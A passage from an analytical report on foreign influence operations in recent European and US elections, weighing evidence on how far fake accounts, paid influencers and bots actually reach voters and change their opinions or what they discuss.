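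The summaries contained very little evidence that outsiders could check. They did not include the list of accounts or technical evidence linking the network to the Russian state. More importantly for measuring reach, the number of accounts and the payments measure effort, but don't show how many Romanian voters saw the material or how many of those voters would have supported Georgescu anyway. His sudden rise shows that many people changed their minds or that the polls missed his supporters. It is compatible with a campaign that relied on genuine enthusiasm, fake accounts or both.

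Later that month the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the money for the campaign about the ideal president to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party with its own candidate. Users had filled the campaign's comment sections with praise for Georgescu. The party denied that it had meant to help him. If Snoop was right, part of what officials had compared to a Russian operation was a domestic campaign that had backfired on the party funding it.

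This doesn't refute the other allegations. TikTok reported removing fake accounts that had promoted Georgescu, and the European Commission opened a case against the company over its handling of the election. In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general charged Georgescu with offences against the constitutional order, which he denies, and said that investigators had found links between online campaigning in Romania and companies connected to Russia. A link to Russia would help establish who was responsible, but it wouldn't show how many people the campaigning reached.

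In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, considered when a court may annul an election because of online campaigning. It advised courts not to base such a decision solely on classified intelligence, and acknowledged that it is hard to prove an online campaign changed a result. In Romania, the published evidence was far from proving that. However, the court's reasons also included undeclared campaign funding, which can break the law whether or not it wins votes.

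### The Netherlands, 2025, and Hungary, 2026: accounts for reuse

The Dutch broadcaster RTL and the research firm Trollrensics found more than 550 fake accounts on X that amplified political and divisive posts around the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. In *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X*, Voltsichina and van der Noordaa explain that the investigators started with popular posts about the election and mapped the accounts that had retweeted them. People in West Africa ran most of the fake accounts. The investigators traced at least 225 to Nigeria and found another large cluster in Ghana and other West African and Asian countries.

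The figure of 550 is the size of the network, not of its audience. Voltsichina and van der Noordaa believe the operators wanted the retweets to make X's recommendation system show the posts to real users, but they give no figure for how many real users saw them.

The investigators started with posts that were already popular, so they could not tell from the retweets alone whether the fake accounts had made the posts popular or the operators had chosen posts that were doing well without them.

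Some of the same accounts promoted posts supporting Russia and Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, before Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026. They had remained usable for about five months after the Dutch vote in October. The network could belong to a business that sells amplification to different clients, or it could have one client with an interest in both countries. The operators' location in Nigeria or Ghana doesn't show who was paying them.

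Two days before the Hungarian vote, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) described in *Hungary for more?* how Storm-1516 had attacked the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, and his party, Tisza. The operation used invented news outlets, influencers who had probably been paid, and commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa. The marketing accounts sound very much like the network from the Dutch election. They may be the same accounts, or Storm-1516 may have used another supplier in the same trade.

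Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found more than 190 invented stories from the network since August 2023. Several dozen were about Hungary, and in late March and early April 2026 the network was publishing new material almost every day. These figures don't measure how many Hungarians read the stories.

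The evidence on audience size is slightly better for another Russian operation, Matryoshka, which makes short fake news videos with the logos of real news organisations. Daily News Hungary's *Russian disinformation network spreads fake assassination and coup claims about Orbán* reported that one video had about 100,000 views because of coordinated amplification. The video imitated the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and claimed that Ukrainian refugees had tried to set off a bomb near the prime minister's office.

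The Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz investigated five other Matryoshka videos and found that they had not gone viral or reached a mass audience in Hungary. Its article, published by EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, quotes Bot Blocker (also known as Antibot4Navalny), a project that tracks pro-Russian bots and had come to the same conclusion. Bot Blocker considered the view counts on X irrelevant, although most of Matryoshka's posts there had around 100,000 views. Real audiences vary widely in size from one video to the next, so such similar totals are a reason to doubt the counts.

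Lakmusz had received links to the videos by email, probably from the operators themselves. A fact-check is therefore poor evidence that the public had noticed a false story.

Orbán lost the election to Magyar, which makes it hard to argue that heavy Russian activity is enough to decide an election. The operations may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how many votes Orbán would have won without them.

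### United States, 2026: views without viewers

Matryoshka began targeting the American midterm elections in early September 2026. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) was based on 16 videos that Antibot4Navalny found. The videos carried CNN's logo and showed fake versions of celebrities telling people not to vote for Democrats.

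The campaign soon grew. *俄羅斯AI假影片干預美國期中選舉* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on Bloomberg and the *Sydney Morning Herald*, describes five to ten short videos a day. The videos attacked Democratic candidates in 29 of the 36 races for governor and 20 of the 35 Senate races. X suspended about 80 per cent of the accounts involved, but new ones kept appearing.

Many of the videos had tens or hundreds of thousands of views on X. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), Bloomberg found that bots had inflated these numbers. A video could collect 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more, with almost no likes or reposts.

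Views from real people rarely follow this pattern. Some viewers share the video, so others keep finding it over the following hours or days, whereas fake views stop when the bots finish. The near absence of reactions is equally strong evidence that the views were fake. At the rate in Twitter's 2016 figures, 200,000 views would have brought about 1,000 likes, retweets or replies. X may not count views as Twitter did in 2016, and some posts draw more reactions than others, but neither difference is likely to explain a total close to zero.

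Inflated numbers may still impress real users or the operators' employers, and may influence journalists. 黃 reports that Matryoshka's operators tagged the accounts of news organisations and sent fact-checkers many emails asking them to investigate the claims. A newsroom that debunks false stories only if they have more than 100,000 views could easily publicise a video that almost nobody had seen.

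Comparing a post's views with its likes and reposts can reveal purchased engagement, but only when the buyer was careless. The same sellers offer views, likes, comments and shares, and a customer could order them in realistic proportions and have them delivered slowly. A mismatch is good evidence of manipulation, but plausible numbers don't establish that the audience was real, and outsiders usually cannot separate real views from fake ones.

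This problem also affects figures for operations that probably did reach people. On 20 October 2026, a new account on X posted two fake videos that made a baseless accusation against a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Researchers attributed the videos to Storm-1516, and NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traced how they spread. Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos in new posts, which other accounts then put in replies to politicians and journalists.

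One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to the security company Alethea, and Meduza reports that one post passed 1.3 million. Some of these viewers were very likely real people, because the three accounts had large followings and had spread Storm-1516's stories before. But it is unclear how many of the views came from bots and how many came from voters in Texas.

View counts also leave out people who hear a story from a politician. In November 2023, Storm-1516 spread a false claim that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with stolen military aid. Meduza reports that JD Vance, then a senator, repeated the claim publicly when explaining why he opposed further support for Ukraine.

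Other reports on the 2026 campaign measured effort rather than reach. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* describes a *New York Times* investigation that found at least 304 fake pro-Trump accounts on TikTok, each built around an AI-generated person. Researchers at Purdue University found a dozen more on several platforms.

After the vote, much of the suspicion about the election came from Americans. In Open Measures' *After the Vote*, which describes one research group's monitoring, Jared Holt writes that thousands of accounts promoted reports of problems at polling stations on election day. Some of the problems were real power cuts or machine faults, and the accounts suggested that someone had deliberately caused them to keep Republicans from voting. Many of the same accounts later called the results statistically implausible.

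The election gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress, and the rumours faded after Trump told reporters that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later shared posts questioning the election's honesty, but Open Measures did not see the claims gain wider support online. Before the vote, researchers had told NPR that they expected Russian operations to turn to voting and ballot counting around election day. Any Russian posts on those subjects would have competed with many similar claims from prominent domestic accounts, as the Internet Research Agency's posts had competed with news organisations and politicians in 2016.

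## Effects on opinions and votes

To find out whether an influence operation changed votes, a researcher has to estimate how the same people would have voted without it. Nobody has done this for a whole election. Studies of real operations, and experiments on ordinary campaigning, suggest that the average effect on votes in a general election is small. An effect too small for these studies to detect could still decide a very close race.

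### Why the effect is hard to estimate

The people an operation reaches are not a random sample of voters. The Internet Research Agency's Twitter audience, for example, was largely Republican. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as party and age, but heavily exposed people may also differ in ways that no survey asked about. Random assignment would solve this. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) notes that the most valid study might send troll-style messages to real users as an experiment, but calls this highly unethical.

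An operation's content can also reach a study's comparison group. When JD Vance repeated the false story about Ukrainian officials and yachts, people who had never seen a post from Storm-1516 could have heard it in the news. A study that compared people who saw the posts with people who didn't might find no difference, even if the story had turned both groups against aid to Ukraine.

Platforms hold most of the data. Bail and colleagues could tell who had interacted with the Internet Research Agency's accounts only because Twitter gave them a restricted file that identified those accounts. The public version hid most of the account IDs.

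Vote choice may also be the wrong outcome to measure, because some operations try to lower turnout, worsen the public mood, or change which subjects people argue about.

### How large a study would have to be

Suppose that an operation's posts would shift an evenly split opinion by one percentage point, from 50 to 51 per cent. A researcher shows the posts to one randomly chosen group and not to another, then asks both groups for their opinion. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which they call the study's power, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect when there is none. Each group then needs this many people:

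(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² = 39,200

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The first 2 accounts for sampling error in both groups, the two 0.5s are the shares of people on each side of the question, and 0.01 is the one-point shift. Because the formula squares the shift, detecting a half-point shift would take four times as many people.

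Researchers who also ask people their opinions beforehand can use a smaller sample. If the earlier answers account for three quarters of the variation in the later ones, about 9,800 people per group are enough. The two panel studies of the Internet Research Agency had fewer than 1,500 people each.

If an operation reached 10 per cent of the 10 million voters in an election, and one in a hundred of those it reached switched sides, 10,000 people would switch. Each would take a vote from one candidate and give it to the other, so the margin would move by 20,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. If the same people stayed at home instead, it would move by about 0.1 points.

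Whether an influence operation could swing an election depends on the winning margin as well as the size of the operation's effect. An effect of 0.2 points is negligible in most elections, such as the 2016 Brexit referendum, which Leave won by 3.8 points. But it could have decided the presidential vote in Michigan that year, which Trump won by about 0.2 points.

If one in every hundred exposed voters switches, that is the same one-point shift as in the first calculation. To detect it reliably, a simple comparison would need about 39,200 exposed voters and as many unexposed ones. If the researcher couldn't tell who had been exposed and had to compare whole electorates, the shift would be only a tenth of a point, and each group would need nearly 4 million people.

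### Contact with the Internet Research Agency

Bail and colleagues surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, first in October 2017 and again a month later. They used Twitter's list of 4,256 Agency accounts to identify respondents who first came into contact with one between the two surveys. Contact included liking or retweeting an Agency post, following one of the accounts, or following someone who mentioned one.

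The main analysis compared 44 people who had made contact with 1,106 who had not. It covered six outcomes:

- how warmly people felt towards the other party
- how they would feel about having its supporters as relatives, friends or colleagues
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their views on ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

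Contact had no significant effect on any of them.

This is weak evidence against a small effect because one group had only 44 people. A simple comparison of groups this size has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.43 standard deviations or more, which is large for political persuasion. Bail and colleagues used a more elaborate model that also took account of age, party, interest in news and other characteristics, but its estimates are still imprecise with so few people in one group.

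They also ran a larger test, using surveys from February 2016 to April 2018, that compared 213 people who had made contact with 1,017 who hadn't. It also looked separately at people with two or more contacts and with three or more. Again they found no significant effect, and the estimates leaned slightly towards less polarisation. The smallest effect this test could detect was about half the size of the smallest the main test could detect. But it measured only liberal or conservative identity, on a five-point scale, and people may be slower to change that than their opinion of a candidate.

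The comparison group may also have included people who had seen the Agency's posts. Twitter had deleted ordinary users' retweets of those posts, so Bail and colleagues could not identify people who had seen them only through a friend's retweet. Retweets were the main way the posts reached people in the 2016 data that Eady and colleagues examined. If the same was true in 2017, some of the 1,106 people classed as unexposed had seen the posts, which would make the two groups look more alike. Bail and colleagues tested how much the missing data might matter and thought it unlikely to change their findings.

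The study is more informative about who interacted with the Agency, and how much, than about the effects. People were most likely to have interacted with it if they mainly followed political accounts on their own side, were very interested in politics and used Twitter often. Such people already have firm opinions. Among those who interacted with the Agency, it accounted for an average of 0.1 per cent of their likes, mentions and retweets. So little contact would need to have a very strong effect for the study to detect it.

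Only the larger test covered the 2016 election campaign. By the time of the main comparison, Twitter had suspended many of the Agency's accounts, cutting the number active on a typical day from about 300 to 100. The sample also left out independents, who may be easier to persuade.

### Retweets that came before the polls

*Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (Ruck, 2019) reported evidence that seems to point the other way. The study tracked retweets and likes of the Agency's posts alongside opinion polls through 2016, using vector autoregression, which tests whether past values of one series help predict another. When the Agency's posts got more retweets, Trump's poll numbers tended to rise a week later. An extra 25,000 retweets a week predicted a rise of about 1 per cent. The polls did not predict later retweets.

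NBC News ran the headline "New study shows Russian propaganda may really have helped Trump". The Washington Post accused NBC and the news site Axios of hyping a correlation. But according to the magazine Reason (2019), the researchers had described their work as a test of "prediction, not causality" and warned that some third variable might be driving both series.

News events could have caused both the retweets and the change in the polls. If damaging news about Hillary Clinton broke on a Monday, the Agency's staff could post about it and Trump supporters could retweet them that evening. Pollsters would interview people over the next few days and publish their results at the weekend. The polls would then follow the retweets by about a week, even if the retweets had no effect on opinion. The lack of a correlation in the other direction rules out good polls for Trump as the cause of the retweets,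 but it doesn't rule out a shared cause. Ruck also found that the Agency's posting tracked major political events, which makes this explanation more likely.

The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. About 137 million Americans voted in 2016, so 1 per cent of them is nearly 1.4 million people, or 55 for every extra retweet. The researchers thought it unlikely that 25,000 retweets alone could have had this effect. They suggested that the tweets were part of a larger campaign across several media, in which case the retweets might roughly track the Agency's overall activity. That is possible, but Eady and colleagues found no sign that people with more of the Agency's posts in their feeds had shifted towards Trump, as they should have if the posts had moved the polls this much.

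### Estimates for Brexit and the 2016 American election

*Social media, sentiment and public opinions* (Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera, 2021) gives the most specific figures for the effect of bots on votes. The researchers collected tweets about the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election, and kept those that clearly supported one side, about 2.7 million and 7.2 million respectively. They classed an account as a bot if, on most of the days it appeared in the data, it did something unusual for a person, such as tweeting at least ten times or repeating the same text three times. Bots made up about 0.2 per cent of the accounts in each country but posted 12 per cent of the tweets in the British sample and 8 per cent in the American one.

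These rules probably misclassified some people as bots. One account that the economists give as an example of a bot repeatedly insulted other users in replies, and it could just as well have belonged to an angry person.

The economists then measured how many tweets people posted in the minutes and hours after a bot tweeted. Human Leave supporters posted about two extra tweets after each tweet from a pro-Leave bot, and human Remain supporters posted about 0.7 extra tweets after each one from a pro-Remain bot. Most of the response came within a few hours, and people barely responded to bots from the other side.

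To interpret this as bots influencing people, the economists had to assume that bots can affect people within the same ten minutes but that people cannot affect bots that quickly. They got similar results when they controlled for the number of news stories published at the time. However, that count would miss a remark in a live debate or a clip spreading on Twitter, either of which could prompt bots and people to post at the same time.

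They then estimated what the balance of human tweets would have been on the day before each vote if the bots had not tweeted. They converted the difference from the actual balance into votes using the relationship between tweets and votes across British regions and American states.

| | Brexit (Leave) | United States (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of human tweets | 62.76% | 48.09% |
| Estimated share without bots | 60.69% | 54.13% |
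| Difference due to bots | +2.07 points | −6.04 points |
| Votes per point of tweets | 0.54 points | 0.60 points |
| Implied effect on vote share | +1.12 points | −3.62 points |

The conversion of tweets into votes is the weakest step. Regions with more Leave supporters produced more Leave tweets and more Leave votes, but this doesn't mean that extra tweets produce extra votes. If a bot prompts a committed Leave voter in Yorkshire to tweet twice instead of once, Leave's share of the tweets rises without changing its share of the vote. Gorodnichenko and colleagues' results suggest that this is mostly what happened, since the people who responded to Leave bots were already tweeting for Leave. The economists also say that the relationship between tweets and votes is not causal.

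The British conversion rate is also extremely uncertain, because it is based on only 12 regions. It is 0.51 in the paper's chart, slightly below the 0.54 in the text, with a standard error of 0.50. Given that error, the effect on Leave's vote could range from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 3, even if the rest of the calculation is right.

The American figure implies that the bots helped Clinton, the opposite of what many people would expect. Her supporters tweeted much more in the last days of the campaign. Yet The National's *Twitter bots may have helped Trump and Brexit, study says* had reported earlier estimates from the same economists as 1.76 points for Leave and 3.23 points for Trump. Either the newspaper got the direction wrong or the estimate changed direction during revision, and in both cases this research should not be cited as evidence that bots elected Trump.

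Gorodnichenko and colleagues also looked for users who switched sides, meaning those who tweeted for one side, retweeted a bot from the other side, and then tweeted for that other side. About 10 per cent of active users in the British sample and 6 per cent in the American one did this at least once. But they didn't report how many people switched without retweeting a bot first. They also identified each tweet's side from keywords, so someone who used the other side's hashtag to mock it could count as having switched.

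### What ordinary campaigns achieve

Experiments on legitimate campaigning provide a useful benchmark because researchers can randomly choose whom a campaign contacts. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns' letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising with nine new experiments. In general elections, contact in the last two months changed a candidate's vote share among the people contacted by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95 per cent interval −0.29 to 0.55). Their best guess is that a campaign persuades about one voter in 800, and at most about one in 175.

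Kalla and Broockman explain this by what voters already know. A party label tells most people how to vote, and by the end of a campaign they have heard most of the arguments they are likely to remember. Contact more than two months before the election did seem to persuade voters, by around 2 points on average, when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had vanished in the studies that checked again later. A study of an influence operation that surveys people soon after they see a post may therefore find a shift that does not last until election day.

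Campaigns persuaded voters more easily when the ballot gave no party label. Among people contacted about ballot measures, such as proposals on taxes or sentencing, campaigns shifted the vote by an average of 3.2 points. The average effect was larger in primaries, but very uncertain. The near-zero result for general elections therefore may not apply to a referendum like Brexit, or to the first round in Romania in 2024, where a little-known independent came first. But both votes had far more news coverage than a typical American ballot measure, which should have made voters harder to persuade.

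Campaigns can also do better if they know whom to approach. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, a summary of the same research (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), describes a canvassing organisation that ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which voters responded. In one state, aiming its later visits at those voters won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets by polls and intuition. An influence operation could in principle do the same, but it would need to know how real voters had reacted, and operators mostly have view counts.

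### Experiments on social media

For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta to remove political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 American election. The experiment involved 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates or turnout. However, the researchers could not rule out small effects on turnout and vote choice, and even the full Facebook sample was smaller than one of the two groups in the calculation above.

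A research brief from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, found that an extra $1,000 of advertising for a party gained it at most 30 net votes. At that rate, the $381,000 that one TikTok user allegedly paid to Călin Georgescu's promoters in Romania would have gained him at most about 11,400 votes. Georgescu won about 2.1 million. Advertising is probably cheaper in Romania, and paid influencers may be more persuasive than advertisements, but each dollar would have had to gain nearly 20 times as many votes to account for a tenth of his total.

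Most presidential advertisements in the experiment targeted the party's own supporters, and many asked for donations. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of advertising as campaigns actually use it than about the largest effect a post could have.

Another of the 2020 studies, described in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, found that reshared posts increased the spread of political news on Facebook but had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions. Fake shares from strangers seem unlikely to change people's minds if genuine shares from friends didn't.

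Social media can still affect political participation and knowledge. Allcott and Gentzkow (2024), in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, report an experiment that removed people's access to one of the two platforms before the 2020 US election. Political participation fell, mainly online. People without Facebook also knew less about general news, and may have become less likely to believe misinformation circulating online.

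The largest effects come from an experiment with video creators whom users chose to trust. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five left-leaning creators from August to December 2024. Some creators mostly made political videos, while others mostly covered subjects such as food or fashion and occasionally mentioned policy. To keep people watching, the researchers offered some participants $20 for each of nine quizzes they passed on the creators' non-political content.

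The participants who took the quizzes watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator. Around election time, both kinds of creator had moved their followers' policy views to the left, and followers of the political creators were several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. Turnout did not change. Most effects were between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, which Chmel and colleagues consider larger than the usual effects of campaign contact or partisan media.

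Part of the gap in policy views and opinions of the candidates arose because a comparison group, which followed creators who avoided politics, moved the other way and became more conservative. This was possibly because its members were spending more time on platforms where right-leaning content was doing well. The researchers also paid people for their attention, which no influence operation can do. On the other hand, viewers who find a creator for themselves may trust that person more.

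Creators who rarely discussed politics seem to have had a larger effect per political video, and their followers rated them as more informative and trustworthy. This makes operations like Storm-1516 more worrying, because they pay real influencers and can use the trust those influencers have built over years. The finding is much less relevant to bots, because new accounts with no followers haven't built trust with anyone, and most people who see one of their posts see it once.

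### Why the effects are probably small

An influence operation on social media usually has fewer advantages than an ordinary campaign. American parties have lists of voters, native speakers, local volunteers and a candidate to promote, yet in general elections their direct contact with voters persuades almost nobody. Operators in another country have to guess what will sound convincing. In 2016 their posts were a tiny part of what most users saw, and the people who saw the most of them had largely made up their minds. Neither Bail and colleagues nor Eady and colleagues found changes in opinion, though they used different methods and studied different periods.

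This evidence supports the claim that routine posts from fake accounts have little average effect on which candidate people choose in a general election between established parties. It also gives good reason to distrust estimates of effects of several percentage points. Gorodnichenko and colleagues calculated an effect of 3.62 points for American bots, which is more than six times the upper limit for direct contact from a real campaign. Their figure also applies to the whole electorate, most of whom never saw a bot's tweet.

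Honest campaign leaflets are a poor guide to how well an invented scandal works. Kalla and Broockman explain the tiny effects of campaigns by arguing that voters have already heard what campaigns tell them, but a fake video accusing a candidate of a crime gives voters a new reason to reject that candidate. Voters may not believe the video, and the candidate will deny it. None of the experiments above tested the effect of such a video.

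### What the studies could have missed

An operation could have a real effect that all these studies would miss, because their panels were too small to detect one person in a hundred switching and included few people with heavy exposure.

Comparing exposed people with unexposed people also misses any effect that the two groups share. Suppose a false story reaches the evening news and lowers a candidate's support by half a point among all voters. If support fell equally among people who saw the original post and people who only watched the news, comparing them would show no effect. The advertising experiment has a similar limitation, because people who saw no political advertisements still talked to people who did. The operations that spread furthest, such as Dark Clark, tend to spread through news outlets and politicians, and existing studies are least able to measure effects that occur this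 way.

The two panel studies also covered only one organisation on one platform, and Bail and colleagues could not observe voting. Chmel and colleagues' experiment suggests that following a trusted person for months can change opinions where scattered posts do not, but no panel study has measured exposure to influencers secretly paid by an operation.

These gaps support the claim that an operation could have decided a very close election without anyone being able to prove it, but they are not evidence that one did. Showing that Russian posts won Michigan for Trump would still require evidence that they reached enough persuadable people there and moved them in his favor, and what is known about the Agency's Twitter audience makes that less likely.

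A platform could run a much better study without sending anyone a deceptive message. When it discovers a network of fake accounts, it often watches them before removing them. During that time, it could hide the network's posts from a randomly chosen half of its users, then survey both halves and check public records to see who voted. Nobody would see more propaganda than they would have seen anyway. The platform could also identify the users the network would otherwise have reached, which would give it the tens of thousands of people such a study needs. The study would still miss any effect the network had through news coverage.

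## Effects on what people discuss and who takes part

An influence operation might succeed without changing anyone's opinion. It could get people to talk about a subject they would otherwise ignore, make a view look more popular than it is, or discourage opponents from speaking up. Renée DiResta says in the McCourt School interview that fake likes and shares sometimes crowd out real discussion.

Agenda setting is the media's influence on which subjects people think are important. McCombs and Shaw found in 1972 that the issues with the most news coverage in an election campaign were also the ones the public ranked highest. Later researchers extended the idea to which aspects of a subject people think about, such as whether they associate Ukraine's president with defending his country or with corruption.

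### Invented stories about Ukraine's president

Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, measured how far Storm-1516, a Russian operation that pays influencers to spread invented news, changed what people said about Volodymyr Zelensky. They studied 11 false stories, released between July 2023 and December 2024, that Zelensky or his wife had bought luxuries. The stories contained distinctive words such as "Bugatti". Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that nobody had connected "Cartier" with Zelensky before the Russians did, and that nobody could discuss the story without using the word.

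For each story, the researchers calculated what share of the posts on X that mentioned Zelensky or his wife also contained the story's keywords. They did this for the four weeks before the story came out, the week of its release and the four weeks after. They compared each later week with the story's average before release. They made the same comparison for Google searches worldwide and for posts that accused Zelensky of corruption in any form.

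| | Posts with the story's keywords | Posts implying corruption | Searches with the story's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before release | under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Week of release | +7.6 points | +6.8 points | +5.3 points |
| One week later | +0.9 points | no clear change | +2.5 points |
| Two weeks later | no clear change | no clear change | +0.8 points |
| Three and four weeks later | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

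In the week after its release, the average story therefore accounted for about 7.6 per cent of all posts about Zelensky, and a few stories reached 20 per cent. X had about 75,000 posts a day about the couple, so the average story's share of a typical week's posts would be about 40,000. But the daily total ranged from 15,000 to 570,000, so a story that dominated a quiet week might have gone almost unnoticed in a busy one.

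The researchers had a language model classify a random sample of 40,000 posts, which helps to show whether the stories added to the accusations of corruption against Zelensky or merely replaced others. These accusations rose by nearly as much as posts with the keywords, which suggests that most of the talk was additional. The increase didn't last, however, and the 11 stories raised the share of posts implying corruption by only about one percentage point on average over the full 18 months.

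Warren and colleagues also suggest that, if Storm-1516's other stories performed equally well, the operation had a sustained influence over 7 to 10 per cent of the discussion of its chosen topics. This estimate seems too high because the stories, released about once a week, had many different targets. Only 21 were about Zelensky or his wife, and if each of those had matched the average, together they would have made up between 2 and 3 per cent of posts about the couple over the period.

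The study provides good causal evidence that the stories changed what people posted. Its method assumes that nothing else changed the conversation in the same week. This is plausible for posts that mention both Zelensky and a Bugatti, since it is hard to think of another reason why thousands of them would suddenly appear. The assumption is less safe for posts about corruption in general. Real news about corruption in Ukraine could have come out that week, and the operators could have timed a story to take advantage of it.

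### Belief, mockery and bots

A keyword count does not distinguish a joke about Zelensky's Bugatti from a sincere accusation. The language model could label a post as a fact-check, but it received only the text, without images or earlier posts in the thread, so it would have missed some sarcasm. Two people checked 299 of its labels. They agreed with 87 per cent of the labels that marked a post as implying corruption, but found that it had missed 42 per cent of the posts that did so. If the model detected stories about a yacht more reliably than vague insinuations, its labels would have exaggerated the rise.

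Posts that supported the corruption claim outnumbered fact-checks by more than 27 to 1, so debunking doesn't explain much of the increase. But many of the people repeating the stories probably disliked Zelensky already. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that the operation's influencers take the stories to communities that want to believe them. The stories may therefore have given his existing critics something new to say without increasing their number.

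Google searches for a story are the best evidence that real people noticed it, because an operator who uses bots to inflate posts on X has little reason to make the bots search Google too. The people searching may believe the story, doubt it or just be curious.

To test whether bots had produced the posts, Warren and colleagues excluded the 20% of users with the fewest followers, and the effects stayed the same or grew. This step would not exclude bots with purchased followers. The researchers also relied on Viginum, a French government agency, which had examined 77 Storm-1516 stories without finding widespread use of bots. Bots did share one of the operation's videos in October 2026, but long after the study period.

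### Fake votes on a Korean news site

A criminal case in South Korea produced unusually good data on bots and public attention. In January 2018, a team led by a blogger known as Druking used software to vote on readers' comments under articles on a major news site, which ranked comments by upvotes minus downvotes. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Disinformation Spillover*, identified the team's accounts from law-enforcement documents, so they didn't have to guess which ones were bots.

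One study examined a single article on which a team used about 2,300 accounts to vote on comments. The team wrote none of the comments itself, but promoted 998 and voted down 247. It supplied 32 per cent of the upvotes and 21 per cent of the downvotes on the most prominent comments. Six of the final top ten were comments it had promoted. It had tried to bury the other four, but real readers kept them near the top.

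The site gave the researchers its records of what users read and searched for. They compared 17,335 people who had visited the article with 3,868 who had visited one of 34 very similar articles that the researchers had left alone. Visitors also saw different comment rankings depending on when they arrived. To measure this, the researchers scored each promoted comment as one divided by its rank, so first place counted as 1 and tenth as 0.1, and subtracted the scores of the comments they had voted down.

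When the promoted comments were more prominent, readers later paid more attention to political news relative to other news. Within political news, their attention shifted towards keywords and sentiment that matched the team's message. This evidence is stronger than a simple correlation but weaker than an experiment, because the researchers did not randomly assign readers to articles or arrival times. It also covers only one article on one site, and readers who looked up a claim may have done so to argue with it. Even so, it is rare direct evidence that fake engagement can change a live ranking and influence what real people read next.

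### Bots and candidates in Ohio

Arceneaux, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Social bots as agenda-builders*, examined whether bots influenced what candidates talked about in Ohio's 2022 elections. The 935,021 tweets they collected from May to November came from 32 campaign accounts, 47 newspaper accounts, members of the public and 2,064 accounts that a detection program had classed as bots. They sorted the tweets into 17 issues and used Granger tests to see whether one group's tweets predicted another's.

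Bots' tweets predicted the campaigns' later attention to four issues, but the press's and the public's attention to only one each. The public's tweets predicted the bots' attention to eight issues. Bots' tweets were better at predicting tone, especially negative tone. Phillip Arceneaux told Donaldson (2026), in *Study*, that bots had "elbowed the campaigns" into discussing some issues more than they might have wanted to. In their conclusion, quoted in the University of Florida's *Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment*, the researchers more cautiously call the impact "moderate".

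These results are correlational, and even the word "moderate" may be too strong. As with the retweets and polls in 2016, the same news could have driven both the bots and the groups they seemed to influence, with the bots reacting faster. The study tested whether bots led any of three groups on each of 17 issues, which makes 51 tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, two or three would come out positive by chance, and the study found six. Some of the supposed bots may also have been very active local supporters, whom a campaign would have good reason to listen to.

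Other research conflicts with the finding that the press barely responded. Duan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Agents in the Hybrid Media System*, found that the topics bots promoted predicted partisan news coverage of COVID-19. Local newspapers in Ohio may behave differently from partisan outlets. The 2022 study is also correlational, and the researchers left causation to future work.

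### Bots among activists

Protest movements depend on people continuing to take part, so bots could harm them by discouraging participation, even without changing anyone's views. In *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024) studied tweets about the climate movement Extinction Rebellion in late 2019. They compared 303 people who had replied to or quoted a bot with 184 people with similar profiles who had not. For each person, they measured the change between the 30 days before the contact and the 30 days after.

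People who had engaged with a bot became more negative in tone, but their support for the movement didn't change. About 7 per cent of them switched between support and opposition, compared with 6 per cent of those who had not. People who had engaged with bots that imitate grassroots political support tweeted more afterwards, while those who had engaged with other kinds of bot tweeted less.

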